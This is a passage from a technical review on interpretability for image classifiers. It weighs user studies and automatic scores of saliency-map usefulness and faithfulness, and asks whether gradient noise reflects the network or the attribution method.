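The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Colin and colleagues offered the explanation after seeing the results, and they did not vary the size of the features within one task. On the leaves, five of the six methods scored between 1.10 and 1.13, a difference of about two percentage points in accuracy. The significant results they report come from comparing maps with no maps, not one method with another. SmoothGrad did as well as the raw gradient on the leaves, so there is no sign that its smoothing did harm.

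### When a map does not help

Colin and colleagues think that maps failed on the foxes because a map shows where the network's evidence was but not what it was. A map might highlight a fox's ear without showing whether the network responded to its pointed tip or its broad base. Knowing the location is enough when one class has snow there and the other has grass, but not when both have similar ears.

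To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes look, using a score that approximates human judgement. Similarity was 0.38 to 0.41 for the foxes, depending on the method, and 0.24 to 0.31 for the huskies and wolves. They suggest that maps stop being useful when similarity is above a certain threshold. The leaves do not quite fit this explanation, because IG had a similarity of 0.41 there and still helped people significantly. In any case, a smoother map of the ear would have the same limitation.

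Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested a different use of maps. They showed 320 people a photograph, the label a ResNet-34 network had given it and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small part of an image that best supports the label. Others saw either a map from a program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier, or the three training photographs with the same label that were most similar to the one shown.

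| Shown in addition to label and confidence | Correct on ImageNet | Correct on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The maps made no clear difference on ImageNet. On the dog breeds, people with extremal perturbation maps did significantly worse than people without maps. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that most participants did not know enough about dogs to use the highlighted region.

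However, these figures come from a deliberately difficult set of images, a third of which were adversarial (altered to fool the network). With those excluded and the rest weighted by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet, people were right 84.8 percent of the time without a map and up to 88.8 percent with one. An automatic rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence was right 80.8 percent of the time. On natural dog photographs, the same kind of rule was right 81.1 percent of the time, more often than people with any of the maps. So whether the maps helped depended on the images as well as the maps.

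The map of the most prominent object is a useful check because it contains no information about the classifier. Yet people who saw it were among those who beat the automatic rule by about 6 to 8 points on natural ImageNet photographs. They also tended to reject more labels than other participants, which helps whenever the network is wrong. A gain on this task is therefore weak evidence that a map describes the network. The task that Colin and colleagues used is better in this respect, since unrelated maps gave almost no benefit.

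The study provides little evidence about noisy maps. Nguyen and colleagues also tried the raw gradient, IG and SHAP in a pilot, but dropped them because they considered the maps too noisy to be useful.

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) made a similar choice in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*. From seven methods, they picked SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM because their maps had few separate regions and little noise while still focusing on the vehicles in the photographs. They then tested 42 people with some machine learning experience on two tasks.

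In the first task, one network had learned to detect buses and trains, while another had learned from wrongly labelled photographs and detected cars, vans and trucks instead. Participants had to say which network was more likely to be right about a given photograph. In the second task, they had to say whether blurring part of a photograph would change a network's answer. Some participants saw maps only while studying the examples, and others also saw them during the test.

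Im and colleagues also drew an "oracle" map from the networks' answers, using simple rules. In the first task, a participant who worked out the rules could read the correct answer off the map. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Map | First task, maps in training only | First task, maps throughout | Second task, maps in training only | Second task, maps throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
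| SmoothGrad | 80.0 | 48.9 | 65.3 | 63.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6 | 66.7 | 63.1 | 58.3 |
| Oracle | 72.2 | 75.6 | 54.2 | 68.1 |

People without maps scored 67.8 percent on the first task and 56.9 percent on the second. None of the differences from these scores was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. But the 42 people were split into seven groups of about six, so most of the averages are uncertain by roughly 10 points in either direction. The study could easily have missed a useful gain. It could also have missed harm, because people who had SmoothGrad maps throughout the first task scored 19 points lower than people without maps (p = 0.010, just above the corrected threshold of 0.0083).

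The oracle result is harder to explain by sample size alone. The maps revealed the answer, but people still got about a quarter of the questions wrong. At least part of the difficulty therefore lay in reading the maps, and a more accurate map would not have removed it.

The participants' written descriptions suggest that maps can either help or hinder people in noticing how a network behaves. On the first task, 42 percent of those with oracle maps noticed the false alarms on cars, compared with 17 percent of those without maps. On the second, when the network had found no bus or train, blurring didn't change its answer. Of the people without maps, 83 percent described this simple pattern, but only 12.5 percent of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps did. Im and colleagues think that explanations can lead people to miss simple patterns.

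### Recognising what a map marks

People may also need to recognise what a map highlights. Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* by blacking out everything except the 5 percent of a photograph that a map scored highest. Participants had to decide as quickly as possible whether the visible part matched a label such as "lighthouse". In the second of two experiments, each with 24 people, the wrong labels were always similar to the right ones, so a lighthouse might be labelled "windmill".

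One study compared Grad-CAM with XRAI, which divides a photograph into regions and scores each region by its IG values. Both methods highlight connected areas rather than scattered pixels. The comparison also included the areas that other people had looked at while classifying the same photographs.

| Source of the visible area | Errors on objects | Errors on indoor scenes | Errors on landscapes |
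|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% |
| Other people's gaze | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% |

Neither method was better for every kind of photograph. Grad-CAM often revealed the lower part of a lighthouse and left the more distinctive top hidden. In indoor scenes, XRAI tended to pick a single item with clear edges, such as a chair seat or a dark computer screen, which was hard to identify by itself, while Grad-CAM tended to reveal the dishes on a dining table. Both kinds of map are much less grainy than the raw gradient, so low noise is not enough to make the highlighted area recognisable.

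Müller and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Lu and others, in which people classified such fragments more accurately when the method produced connected areas instead of pixelated ones. The task favours smooth maps, so this result is not direct support for them. Nobody can recognise a lighthouse from scattered pixels on a black background, even if those are the pixels that the network used. Scattered pixels are much less of a disadvantage when a reader sees the map next to the full photograph.

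### Automatic scores and human results

If an automatic score predicted how well people do with a map, researchers could use it in place of most user studies. Colin and colleagues compared their results with three perturbation scores, and none predicted them well. Some of the least useful methods on the first two tasks had some of the best deletion scores.

They also measured the complexity of each map by its file size after JPEG compression. For the huskies and wolves, methods with simpler maps were more useful, but for the leaves there was no clear relation. This fits their idea that people need simple maps when the network uses large features. With only six methods per task, though, a single unusual method could change the pattern.

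Nguyen and colleagues tested whether scores that compare a map with a box drawn around the object correlate with people's accuracy. The correlations were 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and between −0.12 and 0.07 in all other cases. People often judged the label correctly even when the map missed most of the object, which they could still see in the photograph.

Kares and colleagues tested the widest range of scores. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they showed just under 170 graduates in information and communication technology three photographs with maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. Participants estimated how often the network classified that class correctly, then predicted whether it would be right about six more photographs.

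The estimates were off by an average of 18 percentage points with Grad-CAM, significantly less than the 20 with guided backpropagation and the 21 with LIME. But guided backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven automatic scores, and Grad-CAM on only two. Predictions about individual photographs were wrong 37 to 40 percent of the time in every group, compared with 50 percent for guessing. There was no group without maps, so we can't tell whether any of the maps helped.

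The comparison between methods also has a confound. Grad-CAM maps appeared on top of the photograph, while LIME maps had only a faint photograph behind them and guided backpropagation maps had none. Kares and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the Grad-CAM maps easier to use, although every participant also saw the original photograph above each map.

They then checked whether people made better estimates for classes whose maps had better scores. For two of the three methods, better deletion scores went with better estimates. With guided backpropagation, for example, a deletion score worse by 0.1 went with estimates about 4 points further off. A score for how much of the map falls on the object also went with better estimates for two methods. But with Grad-CAM and LIME, people made better estimates when the maps were less stable.

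The sparsity results are hard to use. Kares and colleagues treat low values of both their sparseness score and their entropy score as signs of a concise map, but the two scores rank the three methods in opposite orders. This would make sense if high sparseness values meant a sparser map, as they do for the Gini index. The sparseness results they call counterintuitive would then be in the expected direction, because people would have made better estimates with sparser maps.

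All of these associations were measured on the same 12 classes. The statistical model accounts for differences between participants but not between classes, so a few classes that happened to be hard to judge could produce a significant result by themselves.

None of the three studies that compared automatic scores with human results included total variation. The closest evidence about smoothness is the JPEG comparison and SmoothGrad's gain over the raw gradient, both from one task with huskies and wolves. This evidence supports smoothness as a measure for that task, but not as a general substitute for testing maps with people.

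### Objections to testing people

Critics can argue that a null result may reflect the task more than the map. Müller and colleagues point out that people can classify a fully visible photograph well without a map, so the map has little to add. This objection applies to Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet results. Im and colleagues' null results are also weak, but because their groups were small.

This concern applies less to Colin and colleagues, whose procedure found gains of up to 34 percent in one scenario and none in another, so it could detect a useful map. The sensible response is to test maps on several tasks and limit each conclusion to the task tested. All of these studies still belong to Doshi-Velez and Kim's middle level, and none tested maps on people doing their actual work. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert.

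Another objection is cost. Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one method in one scenario costs about 50 dollars. A new method needs only a new group of participants, since its results can be compared with the existing ones. That is affordable for a final comparison of methods, but not for tuning. A search for the best noise level, like the one Goh and colleagues ran, could not practically test every candidate on a panel of 30 people. Researchers will therefore still need automatic scores during development, even if they want people to make the final judgement.

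The most serious objection is that a map can be useful to people without being faithful to the network. Colin and colleagues reply that usefulness depends on faithfulness in their task, because people who study a map that misrepresents the network should learn the wrong rule and make wrong predictions.

This is a good way to deal with misleading maps, but it doesn't show that a useful map is faithful. Suppose someone who knew about the husky-or-wolf network's bias outlined the snow by hand in every photograph. The drawings would probably teach people to predict the network very well, even though they weren't computed from it. The oracle maps of Im and colleagues were similar, because rules based on the answers determined what they highlighted. We would still need a faithfulness test to find out whether a map reflects the network's calculation, and tests with doctors to find out whether they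 can use it.

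## Whether the noise comes from the network or from the method

Whether a smoother map is also more faithful depends largely on where the noise comes from. If the attribution method adds the noise, removing it corrects the map. If the network responds to pixels scattered over the image, smoothing hides this. A doctor might then trust a network whose diagnosis depends on isolated pixels, because the smoothed map shows a neat patch over one lung.

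When Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad, they wrote that the noise might reflect "an underlying truth about how networks perform classification" or might have more superficial causes. They leaned towards the second explanation and suggested that much of the noise comes from "essentially meaningless local variations in partial derivatives". Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes the question as unsettled.

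The word "noise" can mislead here, because the raw gradient is not a measurement with random errors. Apart from rounding, it is exactly the derivative of the network's output. Take a network with two pixels that computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 0.2 \sin(10 x_1) + \sin(x_2)$$

At (0, 0) its raw gradient is (2, 1), so the first pixel scores twice as high as the second, which is correct for a tiny change. But changing the first pixel can never move the output more than 0.2 from its current value, while raising the second pixel to 1 moves it by 0.84. The first pixel's high score is therefore accurate about the network but a poor guide to which pixel matters more. So the dispute is mostly about whether the network's response to tiny changes has much to do with how it reaches its output.

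### Why gradients jump

A ReLU network's gradient can jump at each boundary between its linear pieces, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how this affects the gradient as the input changes.

The simplest networks Balduzzi and colleagues studied took a single number as input and had 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer, with random, untrained weights. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted up and down like a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next. They call such gradients shattered.

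Their explanation uses the paths that a signal can take through the network. The derivative is a sum over these paths, and a path contributes only if every unit on it is active, meaning that the unit's input is positive. Suppose that each of two images activates half the units in every layer, and that a quarter are active for both. Then half of the units active for one image are also active for the other. After $L$ layers the two images share $(1/2)^L$ of their active paths, and this is also the correlation between their gradients. For ten layers it is about 0.001.

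Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, reduce the effect because they give every image a route that is always active. With them, the correlation is $(3/4)^L$, or about 0.06 for ten layers. If the network also uses batch normalization (which rescales the activations in each layer) and shrinks what each layer adds, the correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$. For a 100-layer network with all these features, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.7, compared with practically zero for a plain network of that depth. They found the same contrast in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 photographs.

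This supports the idea that derivatives fluctuate for reasons unrelated to the image, but it doesn't show where the noise in a map comes from. The proofs concern untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The proofs also compare gradients at different inputs, which concerns stability rather than spatial smoothness. Shattering can explain why averaging over nearby images changes a map so much, but it doesn't by itself explain the noise within a single map.

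### What SmoothGrad estimates

With an unlimited number of noisy copies, SmoothGrad's average would be

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\nabla S_c(x + \varepsilon)\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[S_c(x + \varepsilon)\big] = \nabla (S_c * g_\sigma)(x)$$

where $g_\sigma$ is a Gaussian of width $\sigma$ and $*$ stands for convolution. The middle expression takes the network's average output over the noisy copies and then differentiates it. That average output, as a function of $x$, is the network function blurred by a Gaussian. SmoothGrad therefore estimates the raw gradient of another function, one with fewer sharp bends than the network's own.

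Using more noisy copies reduces the sampling error in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, while widening the noise changes the quantity being estimated. For $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ at $x = 0.1$, the raw gradient is 1. The gradient of the blurred function is the probability that a noisy copy stays above zero, which is 0.84 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.54 for $\sigma = 1$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the estimate is typically off by 0.05 with 50 copies and by 0.005 with 5,000, but it converges to 0.84 rather than to the raw gradient.

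*AdaptGrad* (2024) likewise points out that the noise width determines the value that SmoothGrad approaches. It adds that the noise pushes some pixels outside the valid range. A pure white pixel, for example, leaves the range in half of all noisy copies. *AdaptGrad* treats these samples as a second source of noise, introduced by SmoothGrad itself, and puts its share as high as 12.6 percent. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) offers a theoretical framework for why adding noise can reduce noise.

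In the network with two pixels, noise of $\sigma = 0.2$ multiplies the first derivative by $e^{-2}$, or 0.14, and the second by 0.98. The map changes from (2, 1) to (0.27, 0.98), so the pixels change places. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, explain such reversals by treating the network function as a sum of waves, some of which rise and fall quickly as a pixel's value changes. The gradient multiplies each wave by its frequency $\omega$, which exaggerates the fast ones, and the noise then suppresses them. For Gaussian noise the combined weight is proportional to

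$$\omega\, e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$$

which is largest at $\omega = 1/(2\pi\sigma)$. Doubling the noise width halves the frequency to which the map is most sensitive.

A map at one noise level therefore shows only one band of the network's behaviour. For a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients, they prove that scores computed at different noise widths can contradict each other. They propose calculating the width that best matches the network's own frequencies, or combining maps from several widths. Noise width is also a problem for anyone who searches for the smoothest map of each image, as Goh and colleagues did with their own method, because maps made at different noise levels describe differently blurred functions.

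None of this shows whether the fast waves matter to the network. Smilkov and colleagues were cautious about their explanation. They found that SmoothGrad helped most when the object had a plain background, and acknowledged that random noise might simply affect some textures more than others.

### Evidence for an artefact

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) argue in detail in *Saliency Strikes Back* that the noise is an artefact. They use Fourier analysis to describe the attribution map as a sum of waves across the image, in which slow waves form broad patches and fast waves form fine grain. They average the results for each method over 1,000 images, using ResNet50V2, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer.

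Maps from gradient-based methods contained more fine grain than maps from methods such as occlusion and RISE, which only cover parts of the image and measure how the output changes. Grad-CAM fell in between. The gradient-based methods also tended to score lower on a combined perturbation metric, insertion minus deletion. Muzellec and colleagues concluded that the grain was lowering their scores.

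This comparison is only suggestive. Occlusion gives one score to a whole patch, so its maps cannot contain noise one pixel wide, whatever the network does. There were also exceptions. On ResNet50, Occlusion scored 0.20, while VarGrad and SquareGrad, which take the variance and the average square of the gradients of noisy copies of the image, both scored 0.36. RISE, at 0.41, was the only covering method that scored higher. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that covering methods may do well partly because they work much like the tests that score them.

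Their next test asked whether the grain helps to predict the network's output. For a small change $\varepsilon$ to the image, the gradient gives the approximation

$$f(x + \varepsilon) \approx f(x) + \varepsilon \cdot \nabla f(x)$$

Muzellec and colleagues removed high frequencies from the gradient, with cut-offs from 224 (no filtering) down to 5, and found that the approximation error stayed close to that of the full gradient. As controls, they replaced the gradient with zeros, with its own values in shuffled order, and with random noise, all of which gave much larger errors. On ConvNeXt and the transformer they also tried smooth blobs at random positions, whose error was at least twice that of the most heavily filtered gradient. The filtered gradient therefore contained real information, and its low error did not come from smoothness alone.

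However, the result depends on the kind of change, because a change without a fine pattern cannot show whether the network responds to fine patterns. Suppose four pixels in a row have the gradient (3, 1, 3, 1). Its smooth part is (2, 2, 2, 2) and its grain is (1, −1, 1, −1). If every pixel gets brighter by 0.1, both the full gradient and the smooth part correctly predict a rise of 0.8. If the pixels instead change by 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, the full gradient predicts a rise of 0.4 and the smooth part predicts no change.

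Muzellec and colleagues then traced much of the noise to max-pooling, an operation that shrinks a grid of activations by keeping only the largest value in each small block. During backpropagation, the whole derivative for a block goes to the position that held the largest value. If the derivative for a block of four is 4, that position gets 4 and the other three get 0. Average-pooling, which keeps the mean of the block, would give each position 1. Repeated across the grid, the max-pooling pattern looks like a checkerboard.

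Measurements at every layer of ResNet50 showed that the grain jumped at the layers that shrink the grid. Using average-pooling for all the shrinking steps reduced the grain. VGG16 behaved the same way. Max-pooling also added less grain when it moved one position at a time, which hardly shrank the grid, than when it moved two or four.

The pattern also appeared in untrained networks. An untrained ResNet50 had about as much grain at each layer as the trained one, and an untrained VGG16 had slightly more. Because untrained networks have not learned to use any feature of a photograph, this is the paper's best evidence that much of the grain is unrelated to what a network has learned.

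But this does not make the grain an error of the attribution method. Max-pooling is part of the network, and the zeros it produces are correct, because a tiny change to a value that is not the largest in its block does not affect the output. The measurements also show only the amount of grain, not its location. A trained and an untrained network could have equally grainy maps with high scores on different pixels.

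### What filtering improves

If the grain is useless, removing it should improve a map's scores in perturbation tests. FORGrad, a filter from Muzellec and colleagues, removes spatial frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient before the attribution method computes its map. For gradient times input on ResNet50, the best cut-off was 10, which leaves only broad patches. At 5, the map became too diffuse to read.

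The table shows the scores on 1,280 ImageNet photographs before and after filtering. Fidelity measures how well the scores of random sets of pixels predict the drop in output when those pixels are removed. The last two columns show the results of the insertion and deletion tests when repeated with random noise as the replacement value.

| Method on ResNet50 | Insertion minus deletion (higher is better) | Fidelity (higher is better) | Insertion with noise (higher is better) | Deletion with noise (lower is better) |
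|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.40 → 0.39 | 0.27 → 0.37 | 0.08 → 0.09 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.35 | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.33 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.23 → 0.33 | 0.08 → 0.11 |
| IG | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.17 → 0.17 | 0.11 → 0.10 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.45 → 0.44 | 0.31 → 0.34 | 0.13 → 0.13 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.46 → 0.44 | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.12 → 0.13 |
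| SquareGrad | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.45 → 0.46 | 0.29 → 0.33 | 0.12 → 0.13 |

The gain is almost entirely in insertion, which improved for six of the seven methods. Deletion improved only for IG and got slightly worse for five methods. A statistical analysis by Muzellec and colleagues supports this, with a Bayes factor of 11.3 for an effect on insertion and 1.8 for an effect on deletion. They treat only factors above 5 as substantial evidence.

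Fidelity hardly changed, which Muzellec and colleagues attribute to the metric's bias towards grainy maps. They tested for this bias with random maps. Smooth blobs at random positions had a fidelity of 0.14, while the same scores scattered over the image had 0.31. They found no such bias in insertion minus deletion, where the two kinds of random map scored −0.02 and 0.04. Deletion by itself does seem biased, though, because lower scores are better and the scattered random maps scored 0.138 while the blobs scored 0.205. The raw gradient, at 0.127, was barely better than the scattered random maps. A filter that gathers the scores into patches removes the advantage of scattering, which may be why deletion did not improve.

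The choice of cut-off also makes the gains in the first column less impressive. Muzellec and colleagues picked the cut-off that maximised insertion minus deletion, separately for each network and method. They report using training images for this in their introduction, but 1,280 validation images, separate from those in the table, in the detailed description. Either way, they did not tune the filter on the images they scored. But they tuned it for the same score, and they could also leave the gradient unfiltered, so a gain was likely. Fidelity and stability are more independent checks. Fidelity barely changed, and stability improved for four of the seven methods.

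The average gain over the seven methods was about 0.06 on ResNet50, 0.05 on ConvNeXt and 0.02 on the vision transformer, which has no max-pooling. This order fits the explanation that max-pooling causes much of the noise. However, a filter spreads attribution to neighbouring pixels, as the blur in the earlier example did, so it can give credit to a pixel that the network ignores. None of these evaluation scores measures that error directly.

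### Evidence that the noise belongs to the network

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that a grainy gradient reflects the network's reliance on sharp changes in its inputs. On their account, a method that removes the grain explains a smoother substitute for the network, which they call a surrogate.

They measure grain by the expected frequency of the map:

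$$EF = \int \omega\, S(\omega)\, d\omega$$

Here $S(\omega)$ is the share of the map's power in waves of frequency $\omega$ across the image, so the expected frequency is a weighted average. A map with 90 percent of its power at frequency 2 and 10 percent at frequency 50 has an expected frequency of 6.8. Removing the waves at frequency 50 would lower it to 2. They replace each score with its rank before the calculation, so unlike the noise score of Myana and colleagues, the result does not depend on the size of the scores.

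Their main theorem links two kinds of frequency: how quickly the network's output changes as a pixel's value changes, and how quickly the scores change from pixel to pixel. Informally, for data such as photographs, where neighbouring pixels have similar values, the highest frequencies of the network function reappear as the highest frequencies of its gradient map. This connects sharp bends in the function to visible grain in the map, a step that the work on shattered gradients left open.

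The proof treats a trained network as a kernel machine, a function that compares the input with each training example and adds up the weighted similarities. For ReLU networks, the similarity resembles $e^{-|d|}$, where $d$ is the difference between the two. This function has a sharp peak at $d = 0$. Consider four neighbouring pixels with values 0.48, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.52, and a training example whose value is 0.5 throughout. Applied to each pixel separately, the derivatives of the similarity are

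| Similarity | Scores of the four pixels |
|---|---|
| $e^{-\lvert d\rvert}$, with a sharp peak | 0.98, 0.99, −0.99, −0.98 |
| $e^{-d^2}$, with a rounded peak | 0.04, 0.02, −0.02, −0.04 |

The pixels are almost identical, but with the sharp peak their scores jump from nearly 1 to nearly −1 between the second pixel and the third, because the photograph's pixel values cross the training example's value there. With the rounded peak, the scores change gradually.

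The theorem relies on fairly strong assumptions. Its proof uses a single training example and assumes that the photograph crosses it somewhere and that the difference between them is linear near the crossing. According to the appendix of *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, the assumption about neighbouring pixels rules out sharp edges, which most photographs contain. The theorem also covers only the highest frequencies. Mehrpanah and colleagues advise caution where kernel theory fits real networks poorly, so they tested the prediction by experiment.

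### Softening the network

They trained networks in which a softer function replaced ReLU:

$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}(x) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln(1 + e^{\beta x})$$

For large $\beta$ this is almost the same as ReLU, while for small $\beta$ the bend at zero becomes a gentle curve. If the theory is right, a smaller $\beta$ should make the raw gradient less grainy, even without smoothing the map.

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks, without skip connections or batch normalization, and varied only $\beta$ within each comparison. They used Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet) at two sizes. For each setting they trained ten networks and stopped each one at a fixed accuracy, such as 60 percent for Imagenette, to compare networks of similar quality. On all four data sets, the expected frequency fell on average as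 $\beta$ decreased.

They then compared attribution methods by the explanation gap. In principle this is the squared difference between the network's gradient and the surrogate's. Few methods have an explicit surrogate, so the comparison instead used the absolute difference between the expected frequency of the raw gradient and that of the method's map. The table gives the expected frequency with the gap in brackets, both multiplied by 10,000 and averaged over 1,000 images. The last column is for a network trained on the full ImageNet.

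| Method | Imagenette, ReLU | Imagenette, softened ($\beta = 0.9$) | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 (0) | 0.202 (0) | 0.263 (0) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.196 (0.005) | 0.247 (0.017) |
| IG | 0.396 (0.007) | 0.205 (0.003) | 0.253 (0.010) |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 (0.090) | 0.202 (0) | 0.294 (0.031) |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 (0.005) | 0.204 (0.002) | 0.254 (0.009) |
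| Grad-CAM | 0.293 (0.097) | 0.177 (0.025) | 0.133 (0.130) |

SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency for the ReLU network by 27 percent. Softening the network lowered the expected frequency of the raw gradient by 48 percent, and applying SmoothGrad after that lowered it little further. Because only the activation function differed between the two networks, this is good evidence that the grain depends on the function the network computes. It does not show that the original ReLU network used the grain to classify anything, and the softened network's smooth map describes only the softened network.

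The zeros in the first row are true by definition, because the gap measures distance from the raw gradient and that row is the raw gradient itself. Its gap would be zero even at $x = 2$ in the earlier example of a saturated network, where the raw gradient gives no credit to an input that the network depends on. Reading the gap as unfaithfulness assumes that the raw gradient is the correct explanation.

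Another weakness of the practical measure is that it compares only the amount of grain. If we shifted the raw-gradient map of a dog until it highlighted the sky, its gap would still be zero, because the expected frequency stays the same when a map is shifted or rotated. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this invariance as an advantage.

Accuracy is a more direct hint that the network uses fine detail. When Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the limit and trained for about 200 epochs, the softened networks were less accurate on new images than the ReLU networks. They interpret this as a result of preventing a network from learning high-frequency information. However, they also note that researchers have well-tested ways to choose starting weights for ReLU networks but not for softened ones, so the softened networks may have been harder to train.

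Some of their other results do not match the theory or other studies. In vision transformers trained on Imagenette, the version with ReLU had a slightly lower expected frequency than the version with GELU, a smoother activation function (0.239 against 0.248), although the theory predicts the reverse. Skip connections slightly increased the grain, whereas Balduzzi and colleagues found that they make gradients more orderly, but the first study compares neighbouring pixels in trained networks and the second compares inputs. Smilkov and colleagues found that training on noisy images made maps cleaner, but Mehrpanah and colleagues saw a negligible effect on the grain.

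### Where the two accounts conflict

Although their conclusions seem to differ, both papers attribute much of the grain to the network's architecture rather than the attribution method. Muzellec and colleagues reduced the grain by changing the pooling, and Mehrpanah and colleagues reduced it by changing the activation function. Pooling and the activation function can both cause grain in the same network. Both papers also find less grain in vision transformers.

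The two papers disagree about what the noise means. Muzellec and colleagues consider it uninformative, so they think filtering it out corrects the map. Mehrpanah and colleagues think suppressing it risks distorting the network's behaviour in unknown ways, and that the explanation gap grows as a filter removes more. The untrained networks are evidence against Mehrpanah and colleagues' view, at least as a claim about what networks rely on to make predictions. The lower accuracy of the softened networks is weaker evidence against Muzellec and colleagues' view.

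*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) argues that the noise begins in the network but is still worth removing. On this account, networks fail to filter out irrelevant features between the image and the output, and these features then appear in the map. The paper's method, Rectified Gradient, removes the noise by applying a threshold at each layer during backpropagation.

Both accounts can be true if the grain is a real property of the network that matters only for very small changes to the input. In the two-pixel network, for example, the fast ripple is real, and a map that leaves it out is wrong about tiny changes to the first pixel. But the same map better predicts what happens when someone covers or replaces a pixel. Insertion and deletion make large changes like these, so they can give the filtered map a better score. The explanation gap compares maps with the derivative, so it gives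 the raw map a better score. Each team's choice of main measure therefore partly determines its answer.

However, even small changes can harm a network's predictions. The adversarial attack in Nieradzik and colleagues' test does so with changes of only 1/255. Someone who wants to know how an attacker could fool the network needs the rapid fluctuations in the map, although the smooth part of the gradient may also contribute to the attack.

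An experiment could separate these possibilities for a particular network by splitting the gradient into its smooth part and its grain, as in the four-pixel example, and changing the photograph along each part in turn. If the output responds to the grain only when the change is too small to see, a reader who cares about visible features loses little by filtering out the grain. If the response keeps growing with larger changes, the network uses fine detail that a smooth map hides.

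## Whether smoother maps are more faithful

Goh and colleagues scored every method on smoothness (AUTVC) and on the perturbation test (AUPC), so their results for two networks show how closely the two scores are related. Lower is better in every column, and noise widths are in units of normalised pixel values.

| Method | DenseNet121 AUPC | DenseNet121 AUTVC | ResNet152 AUPC | ResNet152 AUTVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
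| IG, black baseline | 23.63 | 1.52 | 22.87 | 1.51 |
| IG, one random-noise baseline | 21.51 | 1.62 | 21.05 | 1.54 |
| IG, average over 20 noise baselines | 21.43 | 1.39 | 21.02 | 1.32 |
| SmoothTaylor, noise 0.3, 100 copies | 21.24 | 1.28 | 20.83 | 1.20 |
| SmoothTaylor, noise 0.3, 200 copies | 21.13 | 1.22 | 20.78 | 1.14 |
| SmoothTaylor, noise 0.7, 100 copies | 21.39 | 1.20 | 21.37 | 1.08 |
| SmoothTaylor, noise 0.7, 200 copies | 21.30 | 1.12 | 21.14 | 1.01 |
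| SmoothTaylor, tuned for perturbation | 19.55 | 1.14 | 19.30 | 1.05 |
| SmoothTaylor, tuned for smoothness | 22.14 | 0.99 | 22.52 | 0.85 |

Averaging over more noisy copies improved both scores. Wider noise also made the maps smoother, but it did not make them better at finding the regions that matter. On ResNet152 with 100 copies, raising the noise from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered the AUTVC from 1.20 to 1.08 but raised the AUPC from 20.83 to 21.37. The paper's text suggests that the AUTVC rises with the noise, but its table shows a fall over this range. Across the table's nine combinations of noise width and number of copies in this range, the correlation between the two scores is −0.67 on ResNet152 and −0.20 on DenseNet121, so the smoother maps did slightly worse if anything.

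In the IG results, too, changes in smoothness did not match changes in AUPC. Replacing the black baseline with random noise made the DenseNet121 maps rougher but improved the AUPC by more than 2 points. Averaging over 20 noise baselines then made them much smoother, and the AUPC improved by only 0.08.

Goh and colleagues also tried more extreme noise widths. Here are four settings on ResNet152, each with 100 copies, that gave almost equally smooth maps:

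| Noise width | AUTVC | AUPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.23 | 23.46 |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 21.44 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 20.83 |
| 2 | 1.27 | 24.48 |

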